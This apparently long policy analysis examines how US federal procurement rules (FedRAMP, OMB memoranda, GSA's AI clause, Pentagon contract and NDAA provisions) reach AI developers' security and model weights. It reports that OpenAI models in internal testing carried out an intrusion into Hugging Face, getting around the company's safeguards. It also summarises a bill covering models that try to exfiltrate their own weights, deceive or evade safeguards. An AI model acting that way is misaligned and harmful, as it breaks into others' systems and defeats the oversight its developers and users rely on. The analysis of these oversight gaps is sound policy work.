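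FedRAMP's indicators refer to ordinary controls in NIST's catalog but not to any of the AI overlays, so a provider can get certified under 20x without following them. FedRAMP could add the overlays fairly easily once they exist. On October 13, 2026, it revised the lists of NIST controls attached to 40 of its 46 indicators. But new controls would apply only to systems within the assessment scope. Even a good overlay for AI developers would do little to protect a training cluster or a master copy of the weights unless FedRAMP also changed its scope rule or accepted a broader reading of it.

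### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it had been testing internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The same month, federal agencies began using GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's certified service.

An OpenAI spokesperson said federal customers got GPT-5.6 one day after its public release on July 9, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. That was before the public knew about the intrusion, which Hugging Face disclosed on July 16. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause on July 21. The Department of Health and Human Services got the models in late July, according to an unnamed source in the same article, so its employees may well have started using them after OpenAI's disclosure.

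OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 under its existing certification. The one-day gap suggests that it treated the new models as an adaptive change. FedRAMP's 2026 timetable for transformative changes would have required OpenAI to notify agencies in late May, about a month before it announced the models. The adaptive timetable would have given it until July 24. By coincidence, agencies could have received a routine notice about GPT-5.6 in the same week that they learned what Sol had done in testing.

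FedRAMP, GSA and CISA took no publicly known action against the certification. FedRAMP's director warned slow-patching vendors to stay out of the federal market, but Nextgov/FCW reported that he announced no enforcement action. FedRAMP's public log, which runs to November 16, has no entry about the intrusion or any penalty for OpenAI. CISA could have told agencies to stop using the service, as its predecessor did with Kaspersky's software, but it has published no such directive.

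The government instead kept expanding its access to OpenAI's models. Amazon added GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to its government cloud on August 24, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and Microsoft offers all three GPT-5.6 models in its own government cloud. On September 10, GSA announced a 27-month agreement that lets agencies use OpenAI's models at half price, with no minimum order.

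On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested a briefing from OpenAI. They wanted to know how the models had got around the company's safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

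None of the three agencies has publicly explained its decision, but FedRAMP's rules may explain it. Under the *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), a provider must evaluate whether an incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If not, the provider does not have to report it to FedRAMP. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". If that is right, the incident fell outside the 2026 reporting rule, however serious it was for Hugging Face.

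The 2026 rule may not have applied to OpenAI that July. Services that already held a 20x certification could adopt this narrower rule from July 4 but do not have to until 2027. The older rule required providers to report incidents that involved even a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). If OpenAI was still under the older rule, it would have had a stronger reason to report an intrusion that began on its own systems. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the intrusion.

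FedRAMP might have had grounds to ask questions anyway. Some of its indicators concern the provider's security efforts more broadly, including whether executives support them and whether its security investments are working. Another requires the provider to keep reviewing past incidents for weaknesses it had missed. An assessor could use these to ask what OpenAI had changed since July. But a company can satisfy them by reviewing its failures carefully, so they would be a weak basis for revoking a certification.

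Leaving the certification in place was probably reasonable. According to OpenAI, nobody had accessed the agencies' data. Revoking it would have disrupted the agencies' work without making their data safer. However, the government has not published an independent check of OpenAI's account.

OpenAI also stressed that the models in the test lacked the protections it uses in its products, such as automated review and safeguards against hacking. An agency that uses GPT-5.6 Sol therefore relies on those protections to keep the model from behaving as it did in the test. FedRAMP's indicators do not specifically require OpenAI to have those protections or show that they work.

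## What terms about AI models has the government tried to write into civilian contracts?

An agency that wants evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work can ask for it in a contract. Subject to limits in procurement law, a contract can also settle who owns a model's answers, how the model should behave and what the seller has to disclose. If the seller breaks these terms, the agency can end the contract or seek damages. The main weakness is that a contract binds only the company that signs it, which may be a reseller that has never trained a model.

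In 2024 and 2025, OMB issued three memoranda on what agencies should ask of AI vendors. GSA then spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause for AI contracts, and the clause took effect on October 19.

### Three White House memoranda

The Biden administration published the first memorandum, M-24-18, in October 2024. In it, OMB told agencies to get enough information from vendors to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to write testing and incident reporting into their contracts. For generative AI, it wanted agencies to ask how vendors had trained and tested their models, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and how they prevented illegal or harmful output.

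This came closer to a safety requirement than anything in FedRAMP, but agencies barely had time to use it. M-24-18 applied to requests for bids issued from March 23, 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it on April 3.

The replacement, M-25-22, focused more on competition and control of data. Vendors could not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. They had to make it practical for the agency to move its data to a competitor, and they had to notify the agency before adding new AI features. If an agency planned to rely on AI for decisions that seriously affect people, the contract had to let the agency meet OMB's separate rules on testing and human oversight. OMB also told agencies to favor American AI, a preference that Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* links to GSA's later draft.

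M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It carried out President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that comply with two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors had to supply at least their acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies could ask for more, such as bias test results or information about the hidden instructions that steer a model, but the president's order discouraged them from demanding model weights.

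M-25-22 and M-26-04 both appear to still be in force. GSA cited M-25-22 in its March 2026 draft, and the order behind M-26-04 still applied to agencies in October, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). M-24-18 no longer binds agencies, although M-25-22 kept some of its terms on data and testing.

Like CISA's directives, these memoranda are instructions to agencies, so a vendor isn't bound by their terms until they are in its contract. Dozens of agencies could each have written their own version, but a GSA clause could put the same wording into contracts that many of them use.

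### The March draft

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing procedures under M-26-04. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* pointed out that GSA used its routine process for updating catalog contracts, without formal rulemaking. GSA initially gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the period to four.

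In its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA proposed to ban foreign AI from contract work, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". OMB had only asked agencies to maximize their use of American products. AI companies build on open-source software and published research from around the world, so few of them could have truthfully promised to comply. Even Google might have had trouble, because it develops Gemini partly in London.

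The data terms were stricter than FedRAMP's. The government would own everything its employees typed into a model and everything the model produced for them, including the summaries that FedRAMP's definition may not cover. It would also own any version of the model customized for it, but the company would keep the base model. The seller could not use government data to train models for anyone else or to inform its own marketing and business decisions. It would have to keep the data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended.

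Under the draft, the AI company's employees could look at government data only when "strictly necessary" to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the company had to log each time they did. This protects confidentiality but could hinder safety work, because AI companies sometimes have staff read suspicious chats to check for misuse. A company might not have been allowed to read a federal user's chats until it could show that there was an incident.

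The seller or the developer had to report confirmed or suspected security incidents to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours, then send daily updates until it had resolved them. GSA used FISMA's definition of an incident, which covers threats to "information or an information system" and is not expressly limited to federal data. Read literally, that definition might have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which began on OpenAI's own systems. But GSA also wrote that FedRAMP's reporting procedures would prevail if the two conflicted, so a certified provider could have argued that FedRAMP's narrower 2026 rule applied instead.

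Several terms dealt with the model itself:

- Before replacing a model, the seller had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the new one alongside it, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails, increased bias or made answers less truthful, the seller had to report it.
- The seller had to provide summaries of the steps a model took to reach an answer, including any sources it retrieved.
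- The government could run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend use of the system until the seller fixed any problems.

FedRAMP gives agencies no such trial period. The draft would not have stopped a company from offering the new model immediately, as long as the old one stayed available.

Another term could have become more important than any of these. It would have required sellers, at the government's request, to follow new OMB directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible", even those issued after they signed. OMB could then have added a safety requirement to existing contracts without renegotiating each one, though accepting unwritten terms is a lot to ask of a seller. Law firms that compared the later versions did not mention this term.

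### A ban on refusals

GSA also wanted a license to use each AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system could not refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft appeared soon after agencies were told to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over similar wording.

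Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its model to block detailed questions about growing dangerous viruses, and the filter blocks a question that a health agency scientist asks for lawful research. If no law requires the filter, it is probably a discretionary policy, and the company would have had to switch it off for the agency.

GSA added that sellers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model trained to decline such questions could apparently continue to do so. Many developers use both filters and training, so whether a question was answered could have depended on which of them would have stopped it, regardless of how dangerous it was.

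State and local governments might also have been entitled to this access. GSA defined "Government" as any entity authorized to buy through it under two sections of federal law, and those sections let state and local governments make some purchases from its catalog. A city police department, for example, could arguably have demanded the same unfiltered service.

This was the only term that would clearly have loosened developers' own restrictions on how people use their models. It was also in tension with the seven-day rule, under which GSA wanted sellers to warn it promptly whenever they weakened their guardrails.

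### The June revision

Contractors objected to the ban on foreign components, the unlimited license, the informal process and the range of contracts the draft would cover, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association of government suppliers, wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI. For example, an accounting firm whose staff check their grammar with a chatbot uses AI but isn't really selling it to the government.

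GSA published a second draft on June 17, this time in the Federal Register, and took comments until August 3. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether a formal rule would follow.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals and narrowed the government's license to the purposes in the contract and to features the company already sold commercially. It also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" American models, which was close to what OMB had originally asked for. Open-source components and published research from abroad were acceptable if they brought no risk of foreign control.

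The revised clause would apply only where a language model processed government data, and it exempted models built into common products such as word processors. But it would now cover all GSA-administered contracts, not just the catalog. According to Alston & Bird, these include the government-wide contracts for technology and professional services. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes new protections for sellers, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix a violation before GSA ended the contract.

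Sellers also had to give 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell agencies about GPT-5.6 around June 10, roughly two weeks before even the restricted release of the models.

GSA did, however, tighten its terms on political neutrality. In March, it required sellers to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model was truthful and nonpartisan, but by June it required them to ensure this outright. GSA also deleted its reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogma", but listed more ways sellers might introduce such dogma, including through the choice of training data and a model's hidden instructions.

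No developer can guarantee what a language model will say to every user, and people disagree about which answers are neutral. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, later called the neutrality requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Will identified neutrality and the treatment of open-source AI as major complaints.

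### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formally changing them. Contracting officers could use the clause in new contracts immediately and were required to use it from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its catalog contracts on November 6, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, and GSA has set no date for that rule. The terms do not automatically apply when an agency buys directly from an AI company under the agency's own contract.

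The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, so contractors' internal tools are normally exempt. It also expressly covers document and productivity software if a language model is a material feature, which restores some of what GSA had excluded in June. An agency that buys a word processor with a built-in writing assistant may therefore need to include the clause.

GSA dropped the demand that sellers ensure neutrality. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to indicate uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask how the seller tests for compliance with the unbiased AI principles, even though the clause no longer lists them.

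Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on vendors, but with less room to do so than under the earlier drafts. That seems right, because a company can show what efforts it made but could never have shown that its model was free of ideology.

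Agencies also gained some power, since they can now suspend a model at any time. In June they could suspend it until the seller dealt with performance problems. The terms still include a seven-day notice of weaker guardrails and some form of early access to a replacement model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the early access term into their own contracts.

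### When the developer is not the seller

Suppose an agency buys a tool for reviewing contracts from a reseller. A small software company makes the tool, which sends queries to Claude on Amazon's cloud. Only the reseller has signed a contract with the government.

GSA's March draft would have made the reseller, as the contractor, responsible for every service provider's compliance with the clause. It defined a "service provider" as any entity that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The reseller could therefore have been in breach because of something Anthropic did, even if it had no agreement with Anthropic and no way to change Anthropic's conduct.

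In June, GSA divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote separate duties for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the contractor had to pass these duties along even to companies that might have no contract with the government. Pullin and colleagues warned that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

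Open-weight models made this even harder. A developer that posts its weights online may never deal with the businesses that download them, so the reseller may have nobody to negotiate with. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties for these developers unworkable.

Industry disagreed about who should have to comply. The software association BSA wanted the clause to apply only to developers of language models, arguing that most companies that merely provide a service built on one would be unable to comply. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases models, wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

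GSA largely agreed with Nvidia. Contractors now have to pass the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. In the example, that includes the software company and Amazon, but probably not Anthropic, as long as Amazon runs Claude without sharing the agency's questions or answers with Anthropic. The reseller must use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and keep evidence that it did.

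If Anthropic sold its own chat application directly to the agency under a GSA contract, it would be the contractor and would have to meet all of the clause's requirements. A developer's obligations therefore depend on how it sells its model, as they do under FedRAMP. A developer that dislikes the terms can avoid many of them by leaving federal sales to a cloud company.

The reseller therefore agrees to train the model for accuracy but can't retrain Claude. It can adjust the product's settings, ask Anthropic for help or choose another model, and a contracting officer would probably have to accept those steps as reasonable effort.

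GSA exempts contractors from passing on requirements about foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models with only public weights. The distinction has a security basis, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training for signs of tampering, though few would have the resources to do it thoroughly.

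### Sorting the terms

The table covers the main terms of the March draft and their fate in later versions. Some serve more than one purpose.

| Term in March | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only American AI | Security | Softened in June; some open-source exceptions in the final clause |
| Protect and separate government data; limit staff access | Security | Kept in June; the final clause allows access for support and security providers where necessary |
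| Report security incidents within 72 hours | Security | Kept in June |
| Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work | Data ownership | Kept in June, with more protection for sellers' existing material |
| No training or business use of government data | Data ownership | Kept in June |
| Delete government data when the contract ends | Data ownership | Kept in June |
| Allow any lawful use; no refusals under company policy | Safety, but loosens it | Removed in June |
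| Summarize the model's steps for human oversight | Safety | Kept in June |
| Give agencies a trial of replacement models | Safety | Early access remains in the final clause |
| Report weaker guardrails or increased bias within seven days | Safety and political neutrality | Kept in the final clause |
| Let the government test the model | Safety and political neutrality | Kept in the final clause |
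| Let the government suspend the model | Safety and political neutrality | Strengthened in the final clause |
| Supply documents about the model and its testing | Safety and political neutrality | Trade secrets exempted in June; documents on neutrality still available on request |
| Disclose changes made to satisfy other governments' rules | Political neutrality, loosely | Kept in June |
| Make efforts to keep the model truthful and nonpartisan | Political neutrality | Tightened in June; replaced with a duty about accuracy in the final clause |
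| Pay shutdown costs after breaking the neutrality rules | Political neutrality | Capped in the final clause at 25% of the affected order |

The government's most detailed terms are meant to protect its own data. The safety terms mostly give an agency information or a choice. The agency learns within a week if a model's guardrails are weakened, tries out the next model and can switch a model off. None of the reported terms requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that fails.

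An agency could still make good use of its right to test, for example by measuring how often prompt injection succeeds, to fill a gap in FedRAMP's indicators. The March draft let the government keep its tests secret, so a company would have found it hard to prepare a model for them. But an agency would need the staff and expertise to design the tests, and GSA did not require any agency to run them. The right in the March draft also applied only to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so it would not have covered an unreleased research model.

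GSA used its strongest language for political neutrality. In March, it expressly charged sellers the cost of shutting a system down for only one violation, breaking the neutrality rules. Neutrality was also the main duty it tightened in June. The duty that replaced it in the final clause goes further into the developer's work than a typical security term because it concerns how the seller trains the model. To comply, a developer that sells the same model to everyone might change what its commercial customers get.

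With similar wording, the government could ask a developer to make reasonable efforts to train its model not to help with cyberattacks. GSA probably couldn't add such a term on its own. According to GSA, its January 2026 instructions for deviations allowed new language that aligned with the wider overhaul of federal purchasing rules, or that an executive order or OMB memorandum required. A safety term would most likely have to start with the White House, which had ordered agencies to buy neutral models and had replaced the memorandum that asked for red-teaming results.

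GSA's final clause lets developers keep their own usage restrictions more easily than the March draft would have. It drops the draft's ban on refusals, so a filter that blocks questions about viruses no longer breaks an express rule. But the clause still overrides any company policy or terms of service that conflict with it, and a developer could still face a dispute if its filter blocked work that the agency had specifically paid for.

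## Has any purchasing rule reached the developer's own laboratories?

No purchasing rule in force in December 2026 secures the places where companies build AI models. GSA's clause mostly protects the government's own data, which a developer's training cluster may never hold. Officials and legislators have tried other ways to secure these sites. President Biden offered AI companies federal land on terms that covered model weights, but President Trump withdrew the offer six months later. Congress then told the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors but set no deadline for finishing them.

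### RAND's five security levels

The research organization RAND published a widely used scale for judging such rules in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing its weights:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
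| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang, or a company's own employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

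A company can reach SL2 with good ordinary security. For SL3, it has to keep the weights on a few tightly controlled machines and let fewer employees access them. SL5 would require nearly isolated computers and security technology that did not fully exist in 2024, and RAND thought companies would need the government's help to reach it.

No federal rule uses RAND's scale, so matching a rule to a level takes some judgment. The scale measures protection against theft, so a company could do well on it and still fail to notice tampering with its training data.

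### Attestations about how companies build software

In 2020, hackers broke into the system that built SolarWinds' software and added malicious code to an update. Agencies installed the update because they trusted SolarWinds. Inspecting the finished product more carefully might not have helped much, so President Biden's Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021, dealt with how companies make software.

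OMB carried out that part of the order in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18. Before using a company's software, an agency had to get a signed statement that the company followed secure development practices. CISA published a standard form in March 2024. The signer, normally the chief executive or somebody the chief executive had authorized, attested that the company:

- built the software in separate, monitored environments and required more than a password to get in
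- encrypted sensitive data such as login credentials
- made a good-faith effort to use trustworthy source code and kept track of where components came from
- used automated tools to look for flaws

The form covered a company's development systems whether or not they held federal data, so in that respect it went further into the company than FedRAMP does. OMB's definition of software included cloud services, so it would have included an AI chat service.

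It is less clear whether training a model counted as developing software. NIST published additional practices for AI developers in July 2024, including protecting model weights from unauthorized access, but CISA's form did not cover them. An AI company could therefore have signed the form truthfully by considering only the systems its engineers used to write the chat application, and not who could copy the model.

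The form also relied mostly on trust. A company could submit an outside assessment, but it normally just signed. A false statement carried legal risk if someone discovered it. In January 2025, Biden ordered the government to start checking the statements, but Trump canceled that plan in June. Even a company that followed every practice on the form would probably have reached only SL2, because the practices would stop many opportunistic hackers but not a determined gang or a dishonest engineer with legitimate access.

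On January 23, 2026, OMB director Russell Vought withdrew M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also argued that the process distracted agencies from working out their own requirements and did not account for insecure hardware.

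The complaint about compliance is fair, since a signature is weak evidence of security, but OMB could have addressed it by verifying the statements, a step Trump had canceled. The point about hardware is a better reason to add a hardware check than to drop the software one.

Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for judging it. They may keep using the attestation form, which Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes as now discretionary. They may also require in a contract a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product. For a cloud platform, OMB tells them to ask for a list covering the "runtime production environment", meaning the machines that serve customers. That list would not cover the training cluster.

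Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a move away from a single approach for every agency. An agency that cares about model weights can now, in principle, ask about them in its own words, but it would be one customer making an unusual request, and the company could point to all the agencies that hadn't asked.

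### The Pentagon's rule on contractors' cloud services

A Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, can affect AI companies with no government customers. It applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part. They must protect the information with NIST security measures and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If they put it in another company's cloud, they must ensure that the cloud meets FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent one.

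Suppose an engineer at a small parts maker pastes one of these drawings into an AI chat service to check the measurements. The AI company has no contract with the Pentagon, but the parts maker breaks its own contract if the service doesn't meet the standard. The AI company must also be prepared to preserve evidence after a break-in and give the Pentagon access to it. OSIbeyond, which sells compliance help, warns contractors in *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* that their use of AI already raises these issues.

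The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors protect such information. Contractors had long graded themselves, which allowed inflated scores like MORSECORP's. The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025. A second phase, with many more assessments by outside firms, was due a year later, but the Pentagon paused it around mid-July 2026 and set up a task force, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

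The cloud rule is older than CMMC and does not depend on it. Tens of thousands of companies work on defense contracts, so an AI company has a commercial reason to meet FedRAMP's standard even if it never plans to sell to an agency. The rule probably reaches further into the AI market than any other federal cloud rule.

But although the rule reaches more companies, it doesn't cover more of each company's systems. It protects the service that receives the drawing to about SL2, perhaps somewhat better where the provider is careful. FedRAMP's scope rule normally leaves out the training cluster and the master copy of the weights, and the Pentagon's clause doesn't add them. A thief could therefore take the weights from a research machine even if the parts maker and the AI company had both complied with the rule.

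### Security as a condition of a federal lease

The government also owns land, and AI companies need a lot of it, with plenty of electricity nearby. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, and lease them to companies for data centers that could train frontier models.

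The lease terms were to include cyber, supply chain and physical security standards for buildings, equipment and data, and the order expressly covered model weights that a company developed or stored at the site. Companies would also have had to help the government evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there. Both the security standards and this safety requirement would have applied before a model went on sale.

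A landlord can set terms like these more easily than a customer can. The owner of a site can require guards, locks and background checks as a condition of building there, while an agency that buys a chat service has little say over the building where the company trained the model. Demanding government standards could plausibly have brought a site to SL3 or SL4, but the benefit would have been limited if the company kept another copy of the weights at an office outside the site.

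Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, apparently before any company had signed a lease on Biden's terms. The new order also offers federal land for data centers, including land on military bases, but its main purpose is to get them built faster, and it has no comparable conditions on model weights. The government can still negotiate security terms in individual leases, but it is no longer required to.

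Companies could have avoided Biden's conditions by building on private land, as they mostly do. The offer of federal sites would have been worth accepting only if it brought power and permits faster than companies could get them elsewhere.

### A defense law that names model weights

Congress went further in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, and then to require contractors to follow it by amending the Pentagon's purchasing rules or taking similar action.

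The law's definitions determine how far it reaches into a developer's laboratory. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), the section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". These components include source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. The definition would cover a master copy of the weights even if it were stored on a research machine that had never handled federal data.

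The law also requires security proportional to the risks to national security or foreign policy if somebody steals the technology or tampers with it. The framework therefore has to address the copying of weights even where no federal data is affected, a case FedRAMP's test does not cover.

The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. The strictest requirements for those systems must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which include classified and intelligence systems. If the Pentagon took that standard seriously, contractors might have to reach SL4. SL5 seems unlikely, since RAND doubted that anybody could yet protect weights against the most capable states when those states make stealing them a priority.

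There are several limits on all this:

- **The buyer must be the Pentagon.** A company that sells only to civilian agencies is not covered.
- **The company needs its own agreement.** The law covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. If a developer merely licenses its model to a cloud company, which then sells it to the Pentagon, the cloud company is clearly covered as the host. The developer may not be.
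- **The Pentagon must have acquired the system.** A new research model could stay outside the rules until the Pentagon buys it, although it may share code, data and machines with a model that is already covered.

The framework's treatment of insiders is narrower than some summaries suggest. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, correctly lists insider threats among the risks the framework must cover. But AGORA's text refers to risks posed to and by "the workforce of the Department of Defense" and does not mention a contractor's employees, who are best placed to steal a developer's weights. The Pentagon could still include them, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security and the standard for the most capable systems would be hard to meet without covering those employees.

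Congress also gave the Pentagon reasons to require less. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of any requirement against the harm from slowing AI development. Where feasible, it must design extra protections for all its software systems, though it may add components for highly capable AI. It must also build on existing frameworks such as CMMC. These instructions should prevent needless duplication, but CMMC was designed to protect documents on contractors' computers, and a framework that stayed close to it might bring a laboratory only to SL2 or SL3.

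### Progress by December 2026

Section 1513 set only one fixed deadline, a status update to Congress due on June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment. The framework must include its own timetable, but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* notes that the law sets no date for the framework itself or for the contract requirements.

By early December, there was no public framework or proposed contract rule, nor any public sign of what the Pentagon told Congress in June. The Pentagon may have made progress privately, but for now section 1513 puts no security duty on any AI company.

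CMMC is a discouraging precedent. It grew out of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, and did not appear in contracts until November 2025. At that pace, AI contractors would face their first requirements in late 2031. The Pentagon could move faster this time because it has a program to build on, but it has also paused part of that program.

The Pentagon's leaders have put more emphasis on getting AI quickly. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, in *The NDAA*, quoted a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They took this as a sign of how the Pentagon would balance speed against security, and urged Congress to check that the Pentagon does the required analysis properly. They also pointed to a June 5 presidential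 memorandum that gave the Pentagon 120 days to review its purchasing processes so it could rapidly bring in the most advanced models.

An article in Lawfare is more hopeful. It identifies AI cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely". The argument has some merit, because a stolen model could help an enemy, and military officials understand that problem without being persuaded about AI safety. But Hegseth was talking about how the Pentagon uses AI, and the Pentagon could secure its own networks very well without changing anything in the developer's laboratory.

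Section 1512 required the Pentagon to write a security policy for its own AI and to report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*). Section 6601 deals more directly with developers. It calls for guidance from the National Security Agency on which parts of AI development would help a hostile state if its spies got access to them, and on how to defend against such a state (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*). This is the right question for SL4 and SL5, and the agency knows more about the answer than almost anyone. But a laboratory can ignore the guidance unless the Pentagon makes it part of the section 1513 requirements.

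### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defense act was still a bill in early December 2026. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the full Senate in June has no section whose title announces a change to section 1513. (House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of a House subcommittee's proposals, does contain a "section 1513", but it concerns autonomous weapons and is unrelated.)

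Several proposals would add to section 1513 rather than amend it, especially on insider threats. The committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes sections on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", biosecurity requirements for buying AI models, and prototypes of secure AI data centers. In October, a bipartisan Senate bill proposed a similar combination of compulsory reporting and voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

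*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue guidance on spies and disloyal employees at AI contractors. The guidance would cover sensitive AI systems and "associated development infrastructure", which would include training clusters. It would fill a gap in section 1513, which mentions only the Pentagon's workforce, but following it would be voluntary for contractors.

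Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the broadest of these bills on June 2. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists "covered incidents" involving companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models. The first is theft of the weights of "an artificial intelligence model", which on its face would include an unreleased research model as well as the models the Pentagon uses.

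Gillibrand's definition also includes a model that tries to copy out its own weights or get into the systems that hold them. Another category covers previously undisclosed behavior that poses a significant risk to national security, such as deception, evading safeguards or "unauthorized autonomous action". The Hugging Face intrusion, disclosed the following month, could arguably have qualified.

If Congress passed a reporting duty like this, the Pentagon would learn about failures inside laboratories that companies don't have to disclose under FedRAMP's rules. Some companies might also spend more on preventing theft to avoid having to report it. But a report would come only after the weights had been stolen, and the voluntary guidance would not require a company at SL2 to reach SL3.

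## How much does an AI company lose by refusing the government's terms?

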